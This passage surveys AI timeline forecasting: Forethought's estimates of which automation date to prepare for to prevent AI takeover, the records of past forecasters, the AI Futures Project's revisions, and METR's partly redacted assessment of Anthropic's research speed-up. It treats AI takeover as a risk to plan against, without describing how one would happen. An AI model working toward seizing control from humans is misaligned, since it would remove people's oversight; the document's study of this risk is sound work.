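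Forethought separates work into two kinds. The first is preventing AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Its value is the reduction in the chance of takeover, multiplied by how good the future would be without one. The second is making the future better if there is no takeover, for example by preventing people from using AI to stage coups. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that no takeover happens.

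The note's two authors, who appear as Mia and Will, each estimated how good the future would be without a takeover. They assumed that nearly all the value lies in futures close to the best possible, and multiplied the chances of clearing four obstacles on the way. Mia's figure comes first in each cell:

| Chance, if there is no AI takeover | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handful of people don't seize nearly all power | 76% / 80.1% | 80% / 86.5% | 75% / 80.1% |
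| No other global catastrophe | 97% / 98.5% | 96% / 97% | 95% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good values have influence | 57% / 16% | 65% / 19.5% | 55% / 13.7% |
| Society reflects well and different groups can bargain | 50% / 34.5% | 55% / 41.6% | 40% / 40.1% |
| All four | 0.21 / 0.044 | 0.27 / 0.068 | 0.16 / 0.042 |

Will is far more pessimistic than Mia, but the choice of which date to aim for depends only on the ratio between the values they give each date. By Mia's figures, the future is worth about 30% more if AI research is automated by 2035 instead of 2027. By Will's, it is worth about 50% more. Both also rate 2035 well above 2045, largely because they expect China to have more influence by 2045 and think extreme concentration of power is more likely under a Chinese lead. Forethought says Mia rates 2035 93% above 2045, based on a printed total of 0.14 for 2045, but her four figures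 multiply to 0.16, which makes the gap about 75%.

Suppose a researcher is choosing whether to prepare for AI research being automated by 2027 or by 2035, and she could lower the chance of AI takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario. If the two dates were equally likely, she should prepare for 2027 only if she could lower the chance of takeover in that scenario by more than about 1.3 to 1.5 points. If 2035 were twice as likely as 2027, she would need to lower it by more than about 2.6 to 3.1 points.

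Forethought finds it plausible that people who already know the field well and can start work at once pass the test for equally likely dates, so it agrees with Greenblatt about them. But it suggests that funders who want to prevent takeover should focus on dates closer to 2035. In the 2027 scenario, the AI safety community would have plenty of money, partly from its investments in AI companies, but too few skilled people to spend it on. Forethought doubts that anyone could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars so quickly. By 2035, funders would have had time to start organisations and train researchers. They might also be able to hire human-level AI workers, which they could add much faster than people. The effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year, which would make it about two to six times as large after eight years.

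People trying to improve the future in other ways should tentatively look further ahead, to around 2045. Their work helps only if there is no takeover, and Forethought thinks takeover is less likely when society has had longer to prepare. For instance, if the chance of avoiding takeover were 70% at an early date and 90% at a late one, the same improvement would be worth 29% more at the late date. Greenblatt considers this the best argument against his own view. He doesn't currently agree that so much work should go to improving the future, or that such work has more leverage later, but he is very unsure of both.

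The 30–50% estimate is rough. Most of the difference between 2027 and 2035 comes from the rows about values and reflection, and Mia describes her numbers for both as "illegible guesses". The authors say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first. They still stand by the method, which requires people to consider what a success would be worth as well as how likely they are to achieve it.

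The method also affects the case of Levin's student, whose early work he gave a weight of 3. If that weight leaves out how good the future would be, Forethought's estimate would reduce it to about 2, still well above the 1.2 at which the job and the degree tie. But Forethought's case for early dates is about experienced people, and she is applying for an entry-level job. If she needs two years in the job to become useful, she may have little leverage before 2029, however much the average researcher has.

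The value of some projects depends on when advanced AI arrives, whoever does them. Recruiting school and university students is worth much less if AI arrives in 2027, before most of them can start work. The same is true of supporting candidates for junior political office, who need years to reach a more powerful one, and of building up AI safety research in China. By contrast, detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are most valuable if AI comes soon. Forethought notes that some of the slow projects have to start now to be ready even by 2035, so putting them all off until the date is clearer would sacrifice some of their value.

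### Very expensive projects

Levin's list also includes when philanthropists should spend their money, which Cook modelled. Small changes in probability made little difference in Cook's model, but they can matter much more when a funder is deciding whether to pay for one very large project.

In *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated* (2022), Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, doubted that better timelines were as useful as people thought. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI risk, replied in July 2022 that some projects could absorb nearly all the money available to the effective altruism movement. Supporting a leading AI company or buying large numbers of chips could take tens of billions of dollars a year, and political campaigns could take billions.

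If a project pays off only if AI arrives within ten years, doubling the chance that it does doubles the amount worth spending on the project. Suppose the project costs $2 billion and would do $10 billion worth of good if AI arrived in time. A funder should pay for it only if she thinks the chance is above 20%, so at 15% she should turn it down. Suppose a study is equally likely to move her estimate to 5% or to 25%. At 5%, she still turns the project down. At 25%, she funds it and expects $2.5 billion worth of good, $500 million more than it costs. The study is therefore worth $250 million on average, more than 16 times the highest estimate of what the world spends each year on forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

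The figures are invented, and the result depends on them. If the funder started at 60%, the same study could move her only to 50% or 70%. She would pay for the project either way, so the study would be worth nothing. It would also be worth nothing to the funder who started at 15% if it could raise her estimate by at most five percentage points.

Shulman pointed out that AI timelines also affect projects that have nothing to do with AI. If there is a 50% chance of AGI within 20 years, a technology that takes 30 years to have its effect loses more than half its importance, because AGI will more likely than not arrive first. He also mentioned protective equipment and better detection of diseases, which compete with AI projects for the same money. To compare them, a funder needs to estimate how much good the AI projects would do, which depends on when AGI arrives.

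Brundage doubted that the decision to fund a particular AI company depends on timing as much as it seems to. Funding the company could still be worthwhile if AI came late, because it might shape policy and public attitudes in the meantime. If funding it was a bad idea, he thought the reason would probably be something other than timing, such as making companies race harder. But he said he would probably include Shulman's point if he rewrote his article, as a prominent counterexample that justified some further work on timelines.

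### Who will make the decisions in government

The first item on Levin's list was whether the current US administration, or the companies it governs, will make the most important decisions about AI. The administration's term ends in January 2029, a few weeks after his hypothetical student would graduate. If most of these decisions come before then, anyone who wants to influence them needs to persuade the people in office now.

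One commenter, OscarD, applied this to people who specialise in working with one political party. The Republicans hold the presidency until January 2029, and he gave the Democrats about a 50% chance of holding it after that. If 15% of the important decisions fall in the current term, as in Greenblatt's shares, Republican administrations can expect to make about 58% of them. The figure rises to 64% with Kokotajlo's 28% chance of top-expert AI by the end of the term, and to 72% with Levin's leverage-adjusted share of 44%. A specialist with no strong preference has a slight reason to choose the Republicans at 58% and a strong one at 72%. An organisation that can hire several people could instead divide them between the parties.

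Levin also asked whether the people who make the decisions will remember what anyone said in 2025. If they won't, someone choosing between writing for the public now and training researchers has more reason to choose training. Answering this requires more than a forecast of when AI will arrive, because a politician might remember a convincing argument for ten years or forget it in a week.

David Manheim, another commenter, objected that the difference between five and seven years does not change which policies the country will need if it faces 90% unemployment or a threat to human survival. He accepted that there would be important political differences. His argument is persuasive for a law a legislature could pass in a few months if it had to, but weaker for anything a government has to build.

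### Electricity supply

Data centres need power soon after they open, but utilities can take years to provide new transmission lines and grid connections, as Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up*. According to figures from the insurance broker Howden, reported in *A ‘mismatch in timing’* (Arshad, 2026), data centres' demand for power is growing by 19% a year, while the grid is growing by 2%. At those rates, demand doubles in about four years and the grid in 35. Data centres use only a small part of the grid's power, so the whole grid doesn't have to keep pace with them, but a region where many open at once can run short.

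Suppose a regulator has to approve a transmission line that will take seven years to build. If data centres' demand for power keeps growing by 19% a year, it will be 3.4 times today's level by the time the line opens. If growth slows to 10%, it will be about twice today's level. New data centres, and perhaps new factories and homes, will have to wait for a connection if she approves too little capacity, but households may end up paying for lines that nobody needs if she approves too much.

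At 19% annual growth, demand rises by 42% in two years. A regulator who expects a given level of demand in 2033 will be badly short of capacity if that demand arrives in 2031, and by then it will be too late to start another line, which takes seven years to build.

Her decision depends more on how many data centres companies will build in her region and how efficient their chips will be than on when transformative AI arrives. A timeline can still help, because companies that expect AI to do most jobs within a few years have reason to build faster than those that expect it in the 2040s. But she would have to turn the date into a forecast of power demand, and investors' forecasts, which would help her most, are rarely public.

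The regulator can also reduce how much she has to know in advance. Cohen, Beyer and Shwisberg argue in *Planning for Uncertain Data Center Demand* that planning the whole power system ahead of time can lower costs and preserve flexibility. For example, she could secure the line's route and permits now and commit to construction later. This would cost money even if she never built the line, but it would shorten the wait if demand grew quickly, and for a year or two a better forecast could still change what she builds.

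## How accurate AI forecasts have been and what would improve them

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive. But many of the same people have also forecast nearer-term outcomes, such as test results and company revenue, and enough of those dates have passed to check those forecasts. Most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

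In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with what superforecasters, AI experts, company leaders, the public and Todd himself had expected. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Only company leaders tended to overestimate it, and only slightly. Todd thinks someone who took a leader's "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

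Many of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue times 12.

| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
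| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of hard programming problems | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
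| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in a December 2024 survey: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the mathematics and programming tests were higher than most people's but still much too low. He had also put the chance of AI solving a major open problem by the end of 2027 at only 7%, because he thought there might be a large gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having a new idea. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who correctly predicted that AI would solve such a problem, though the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

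Todd gives two main reasons for his errors. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. A rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so a test on which AI seems to be making little progress may be only a few doublings from a top score. He says his forecasts improved once he had corrected both mistakes, by the end of 2025.

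This scoring probably overstates how lopsided the errors were. When Todd wrote, a forecast for the end of 2026 could already have been proven too low, but not yet too high. His own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may yet prove too high. Several of the misses also come from a single surprise, that the faster trend continued. Still, the largest errors are too big for these effects to explain. FrontierMath scores, for example, came close to his 2030 forecast more than three years early.

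A consistent error is less harmful than a random one, because a planner can correct for it. But this works only while forecasters keep making the same mistake, and many earlier generations of AI forecasters erred in the opposite direction.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute had found much the same thing with older forecasts. Between June and October 2022, it brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which asked about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the superforecasters and the subject experts were about equally accurate overall.

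Both groups underestimated AI, though, and the superforecasters did so by more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to the scores language models went on to reach:

| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
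| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The experts thought each of the three results 2.2 to 3.5 times as likely as the superforecasters did. Someone who had trusted both groups equally in 2022 should now favour the experts on AI, perhaps by two or three to one. That is a reason to listen to the experts more, but not to ignore the superforecasters. The odds would be about 17 to 1 if the three results were independent, but they aren't, because language models in general improved faster than people expected.

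Participants in the tournament also predicted when advanced AI would arrive, defined by four tests, including a two-hour conversation in which judges try to identify the machine. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports a median of 2060 for superforecasters and 2046 for experts. Since nobody would know the answer for years, the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. Four months of discussion brought the superforecasters' dates closer together but moved the AI specialists' dates further apart.

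Some of the long-range answers contradict each other. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would by 2100. The 2100 figure should be at least as high, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. Hadshar notes that there is little evidence on how accurate anyone's long-range forecasts are, or on whether the superforecasters' skill carries over to technical subjects.

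### Test scores are easier to forecast than effects

Some people did forecast AI capabilities well. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about the coming year, and Epoch AI later analysed the results. The respondents were far from typical. The organisers had recruited mainly through X and a newsletter about AI, and half the respondents expected human-level AI by 2030.

| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
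|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is an expert's score) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

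The group's median for FrontierMath was almost exactly right. Todd, who forecast more than half a year later, expected AI to score lower at the end of 2026 than it actually did at the end of 2025. The people who underestimated Cybench scores tended to reason that the test was hard instead of extending the trend in scores. Several also thought companies would be reluctant to report high hacking scores.

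Forecasts of AI's effects were worse, and the errors went in both directions. Respondents expected about half the revenue the companies earned, partly because the starting figure in the survey was out of date. Even from the correct figure, growth of two to three times a year would have produced a forecast of at most $19 billion, still far too low. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for help with biological and similar weapons from "medium" to "high", which it did. But they expected about three times as much public concern as there was.

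Todd says that most forecasters, including him, correctly expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now. This is reassuring about their judgement but doesn't help settle when such effects will come, because people who expect a transformed economy in 2030 and people who expect one in 2080 both predicted a fairly normal 2026. There are also fewer forecasting questions about economic effects, and the data arrive more slowly. Forecasters have the shortest record on these effects, which people need to know about when deciding how much electricity to supply or whether to take a degree.

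### A team that moved its dates in April and August

The AI Futures Project publishes its reasons whenever it changes a forecast, so its posts show what evidence leads a careful team to revise its views. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), published early in the year, found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65% of the pace in the team's own scenario, *AI 2027*. As more data arrived, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75% in July, and the team put it at 70–90% in August.

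The team's forecasts start with the "automated coder", the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

Most of the evidence was public. METR had published a new version of its time-horizon measurements, and three new models had kept up the fast growth seen since 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates from the new data that the doubling time for recent models is about three and a half months, half the original estimate of seven. At that rate, the time horizon grows about tenfold a year, rather than about 3.3-fold. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, and Lifland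 cut his to 4.5.

Another change was a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo had thought that an automated coder would need to complete, with 80% success, tasks that take a person three years. After seeing how capable Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was, he lowered this to one year, though no measurement had shown that one year was right or that three was wrong. Dividing the requirement by three removes about 1.6 doublings. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, the lower threshold brings the forecast date forward by about six months, more than a third of the total change.

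In August the team wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that its timelines "haven't changed much", although Kokotajlo's median had moved about seven months earlier since April, to November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030. Their methods had changed more. They were unhappy relying on the time horizon because nobody knows what task length corresponds to an automated coder, so they added two alternatives, AI company revenue and coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers.

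The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that the gain from AI, meaning uplift minus one, doubles at regular intervals:

months until automated coder = d × log₂[(U − 1) / (u − 1)]

Here u is today's uplift, U is the uplift an automated coder would provide, and d is the doubling time in months. Kokotajlo's median estimates were u = 2, U = 20 and d = 5. The gain (uplift minus 1) then has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a forecast of May 2028.

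The answer depends heavily on u, the current uplift from AI, which should be the easiest of the three to measure because it describes the present. A METR study found an uplift of at most 1.2, though METR thought its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. A survey of Anthropic's staff gave an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the automated coder would arrive in May 2029 if the uplift is 1.2 and in September 2027, about 20 months earlier, if it is 4.

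The time-horizon, revenue and uplift methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. But each method only estimated how capable an AI would have to be to count as an automated coder. The dates all came from the same model of how fast AI would reach that level, so an error in that model could make all three wrong.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Three months later they did turn out to be wrong, according to METR. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had let METR study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees.

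METR concluded that since October 2025 Anthropic had probably been improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines many tests had risen 1.9 times as fast as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that not everyone on the METR team agreed with the main estimate.

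METR confidently ruled out faster growth in computing power as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it, although other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. One researcher told METR that colleagues used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, but now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was the biggest factor. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

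Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall AI progress would mean a much larger speed-up in researchers' work. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but was not involved in the assessment. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double overall progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, making methods improve k times as fast requires k² times as much labour. To allow for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI, Cotra takes k to be between 2 and 3, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. She raises the estimate to about 10 times because new ideas get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

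That number is very uncertain, as Cotra says, but it shows why METR's finding mattered so much. In August, Kokotajlo had put the uplift from AI at 2. If the uplift is 10, his simple formula gives an automated coder in about five months instead of 21.

### What Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic told METR it wanted to protect confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

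Readers can see the scores on the combined index, but not Anthropic's estimates of how fast its methods are improving, its forecasts for a future model, or METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details of that analysis too. Anyone forecasting 2027 would want those details more than another test score, because they bear on whether the acceleration will continue.

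METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa, Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from numbers in that version that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's conclusion that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

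METR received free use of Anthropic's models but no other payment from the company. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. People who rely on the estimate have to trust METR, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

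### The November forecast

Five days after METR published, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed down. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. In the update, the team also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

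The METR assessment was the biggest reason for the change. The team calculated that AI was making overall progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This figure follows if the pace has risen to 1.9 times the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Even in Kokotajlo's version of the team's August model, the chance of reaching 1.7 by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

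They then tried several ways of forecasting from the new starting point. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI could automate gave late 2027, and extending what staff said about their own productivity gave mid-2028. They also reran their existing model and kept only the simulated futures in which AI's contribution had reached 1.7 by November, which gave a median of February 2027. When they also required the contribution to have been only 1.2 in May, the date was later.

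### Learning or unreliability

There is a good case that the team was learning. It had said in advance how unlikely the new evidence would be, so readers could see how badly its model had failed. When something happens that a forecaster thought had a 4% chance, a large revision may be right. Suppose she thinks there is a 75% chance that AI is on a slow path and a 25% chance that it is on a fast one, and that a finding like METR's has a 4% chance of appearing on the slow path and a 40% chance on the fast one. After seeing it, she should raise her probability of the fast path from 25% to 77%.

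However, the 4% has to include the chance that the finding is mistaken. If errors were so easy to make that METR had a 20% chance of reaching the same estimate while AI was on the slow path, she should move only to 40%. (All these numbers are invented.) The redactions do harm here because someone who hasn't seen the evidence might reasonably stop at the smaller revision, even if someone who has seen it might reasonably be sure of the larger one.

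A forecaster who uses evidence well also shouldn't be able to predict which way her next revision will go, because if she could, she should make it now. In April, August and November, the AI Futures Project moved its dates earlier. Three moves in the same direction would happen a quarter of the time by chance, and in 2025 the team had moved them later, so the three moves are weak evidence of a persistent bias.

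The argument that the team's forecasts are unreliable is that it could have foreseen much of this. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks before METR published. He was surprised that so many people were surprised. Ryan Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In a second post, *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), Mowshowitz argued that many people were making revisions they should have made months earlier, and that some were now going too far. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

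The earlier evidence was easier to interpret in hindsight, though. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd had listed several explanations for Anthropic's strong results in the spring. The company might have been catching up with its rivals, or might have trained an unusually large model, a jump it could not keep repeating. He also considered whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but doubted it.

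More seriously, the team reached no strong conclusions about why its model had failed, and described its analysis as highly preliminary. The February 2027 median came from the same model, which may still have whatever was wrong with it in August.

The team seems better at reporting what AI can do now than at predicting from that when advanced AI will arrive. Its date could still be wrong by a year or more in either direction. An error of that size could easily reverse a student's choice between a job and a two-year degree, but it hardly matters to a foundation choosing between plans for 2030 and plans for 2060. The November forecast can also be checked sooner than most AI timelines. If nobody slows AI down, everyone will know within about 13 months whether a superhuman AI researcher arrived in 2027.

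### Better measurements and access to company data

Forecasters need harder tests of AI models. A model that scores 94% on FrontierMath has almost no room left to improve, and METR warned that Anthropic's tests were increasingly reaching the same limit. Forecasters also need tests of work that is hard to specify or grade, because METR could not tell whether Anthropic's progress was equally fast on such work. Epoch AI suggests collecting more data on AI's effects in the world, because having less data to extrapolate from is probably one reason forecasters did worse on questions about those effects.

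Access to company data would probably help more. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos model, with no lasting change in pace. The unreleased models made that hard to believe. A company could share such data without explaining how it built its models, by publishing a score for each internal model and the date when staff began using it.

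Companies could also make the figures they already publish more useful. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what question Anthropic put to its staff and how long they spent answering it. It suggests that the company state its own view of how much AI speeds up its researchers, define that speedup precisely, and explain its reasoning even if it has to leave out some evidence. This would take Anthropic very little effort and would narrow the range for u, which moved the simple forecast by 20 months.

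There is a real argument for secrecy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said the redacted details could show other companies how to go faster. Regulators or legislatures could see those details without publishing them, and Mowshowitz has urged the US Congress to demand the full assessment. Outside evaluators could also work inside the companies. Chan and Huamani report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this in September and that OpenAI's Sam Altman also supported it.

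### Finding forecasters with good records

Weighting forecasts by each forecaster's past accuracy should help too. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to use LEAP to identify the people who are best at forecasting AI, because it has found that typical experts and superforecasters often underestimate progress. One candidate is Cotra, who came third of the 421 people in the 2025 survey.

Separating skill from luck will take time. If AI advances faster than expected for two years, everyone who habitually guesses high will look skilled, whether or not they would notice a slowdown. A good test would include years when progress was slower than expected, and questions on which high guessers were likely to be wrong, such as public concern or employment. The same forecaster can also err in different directions on different questions. Todd's forecast was too low on mathematics and may be too high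 on revenue.

### Forecasts made by AI

AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares them with people on questions drawn from regularly updated data, such as share prices and economic statistics, and on questions from forecasting sites, which often concern one-off events. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found several systems whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from forecasting sites, which no model had done before. Cassi AI's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the answers of several models.

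The comparison has weaknesses. The superforecasters last took part in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions, and the margins of error overlap. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* estimated that same month that the very best human forecasters were still slightly ahead and that AI would catch up in about six months. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the questions resolved so far are mostly short-range and rich in data, which favours AI, and that the test leaves out teamwork and choosing good questions. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but its criticism of the questions is correct.

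People have also underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger recall in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match top forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two years, which appears to have been closer.

AI systems may improve forecasts of AI timelines mainly by making many more of them. An AI system can answer thousands of short questions, which would show much sooner which methods work. It can also do the tedious work of estimating how one event would change the chance of another, which would make it easy to produce the conditional forecasts a planner needs. But an AI system working from public information would have had the same trouble as Lifland and Kokotajlo in August, because Anthropic had not published what METR later saw.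 Good forecasts of next month's share prices also don't show that a system can forecast something that has never happened.

### What more research can't settle

The speed of AI progress depends partly on decisions people haven't made yet. Amodei called on the industry in September 2026 to slow down so that safety work could catch up. Lifland and colleagues assumed no such slowdown in their forecast, and in the same post they urged companies to pause. If they persuade enough people, superhuman AI researchers won't arrive in 2027, but that wouldn't prove their forecast wrong.

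A planner therefore has to adjust the published number for the chance of a slowdown, which it leaves out. Suppose there is a 60% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 without a slowdown, and a 30% chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent it. The chance that it arrives in 2027 is then 42% (0.7 × 0.6). Perfect knowledge of the technology would settle whether it would arrive without a slowdown, but the chance of a slowdown would still be 30%. Forecasters can estimate that chance, and superforecasters have a better record on political questions than on AI, but they can't know a decision that executives and officials haven't made yet.

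Small errors in measuring an exponential trend also become large errors in the forecast date. In the August uplift formula, the automated coder is 17 months away if the doubling time is four months, and more than 25 months away if it is six. Each new measurement should narrow that range. But forecasters still won't know how capable AI has to be before a company would rather do without its human engineers, and they may not find out until companies are close to making that choice.

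## The objection that good plans do not depend on timing

If research can't narrow the date much, planners may do better with plans that work no matter when advanced AI arrives. Some people who know the subject well go further and argue that even a much better forecast would rarely change what anyone should do. If they are right, the first premise of the case for forecasting is false, and it makes sense that so few people work on forecasting.

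### Brundage's case

Miles Brundage, who had worked in AI policy for about ten years, roughly four of them at OpenAI, made this argument in July 2022. He accepted that people should plan differently for AI next year than for AI in a century, but he thought the right actions were mostly the same across the range of dates that informed people found plausible. AI developers should settle what research to publish, get better at assessing the risks of their systems, and share what they learn about safety. Competent, well-meaning people should take jobs in companies and governments. Governments should make a serious start on regulation, and researchers should do basic work on safety and policy. Much of this helps with AI systems that already exist, and practice on those systems builds habits that will matter for more powerful ones.

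He also thought that timelines research had achieved most of what it could. One of its purposes had been to convince people that AGI this century was reasonable to discuss. By 2022 there were credible surveys of AI researchers, a book by Stuart Russell (co-author of the leading AI textbook), and several government reports that took the idea seriously. Slightly better evidence of the same kind was unlikely to persuade anyone still unconvinced, and governments often act without a consensus.

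Brundage's other reasons were weaker, as he said himself. In his years of policy work he had seen few cases where more confidence about dates would have helped much. He also worried that heavy investment in timelines would look like idle speculation to outsiders. He was thinking of the confidence that comes from surveys and trend lines, and explicitly set aside anything like a "message from the future". So his claim is mainly about the forecasts people can actually get, and he still rated timelines far above a random research topic. (A copy of his post on LessWrong begins with a note disowning it, but the note appears to come from the person who reposted it.)

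One commenter thought timelines matter even less than Brundage said, but disputed his list of things to do instead. They thought that regulating AI might well be a bad idea, and that efforts to place well-meaning people at AI companies had probably done more harm than good. Brundage replied that he should have distinguished the actions he thought were good at any date from those every reasonable observer would support. A plan can be a mistake even if its merits don't depend on timing. A funder who isn't sure whether regulation helps might learn more from studying that question than from studying when advanced AI will arrive. This supports Brundage's view of timelines research, but makes his list less useful as a substitute for it.

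### Knowing early and being there

Brundage's best evidence comes from OpenAI. Between 2020 and 2022, he and his colleagues were highly confident that AI would get much better at producing text and images, because they knew what their own company and others were working on. Brundage says this didn't help them prepare much. When the systems arrived, people still had to study what each one could do, including risks that he thinks nobody could have anticipated. They also had to coordinate with other organisations and warn people who had ignored the earlier forecasts. All of this required people to be there at the time. This is one person's account of two years, but he had reliable advance knowledge, which most forecasters lack.

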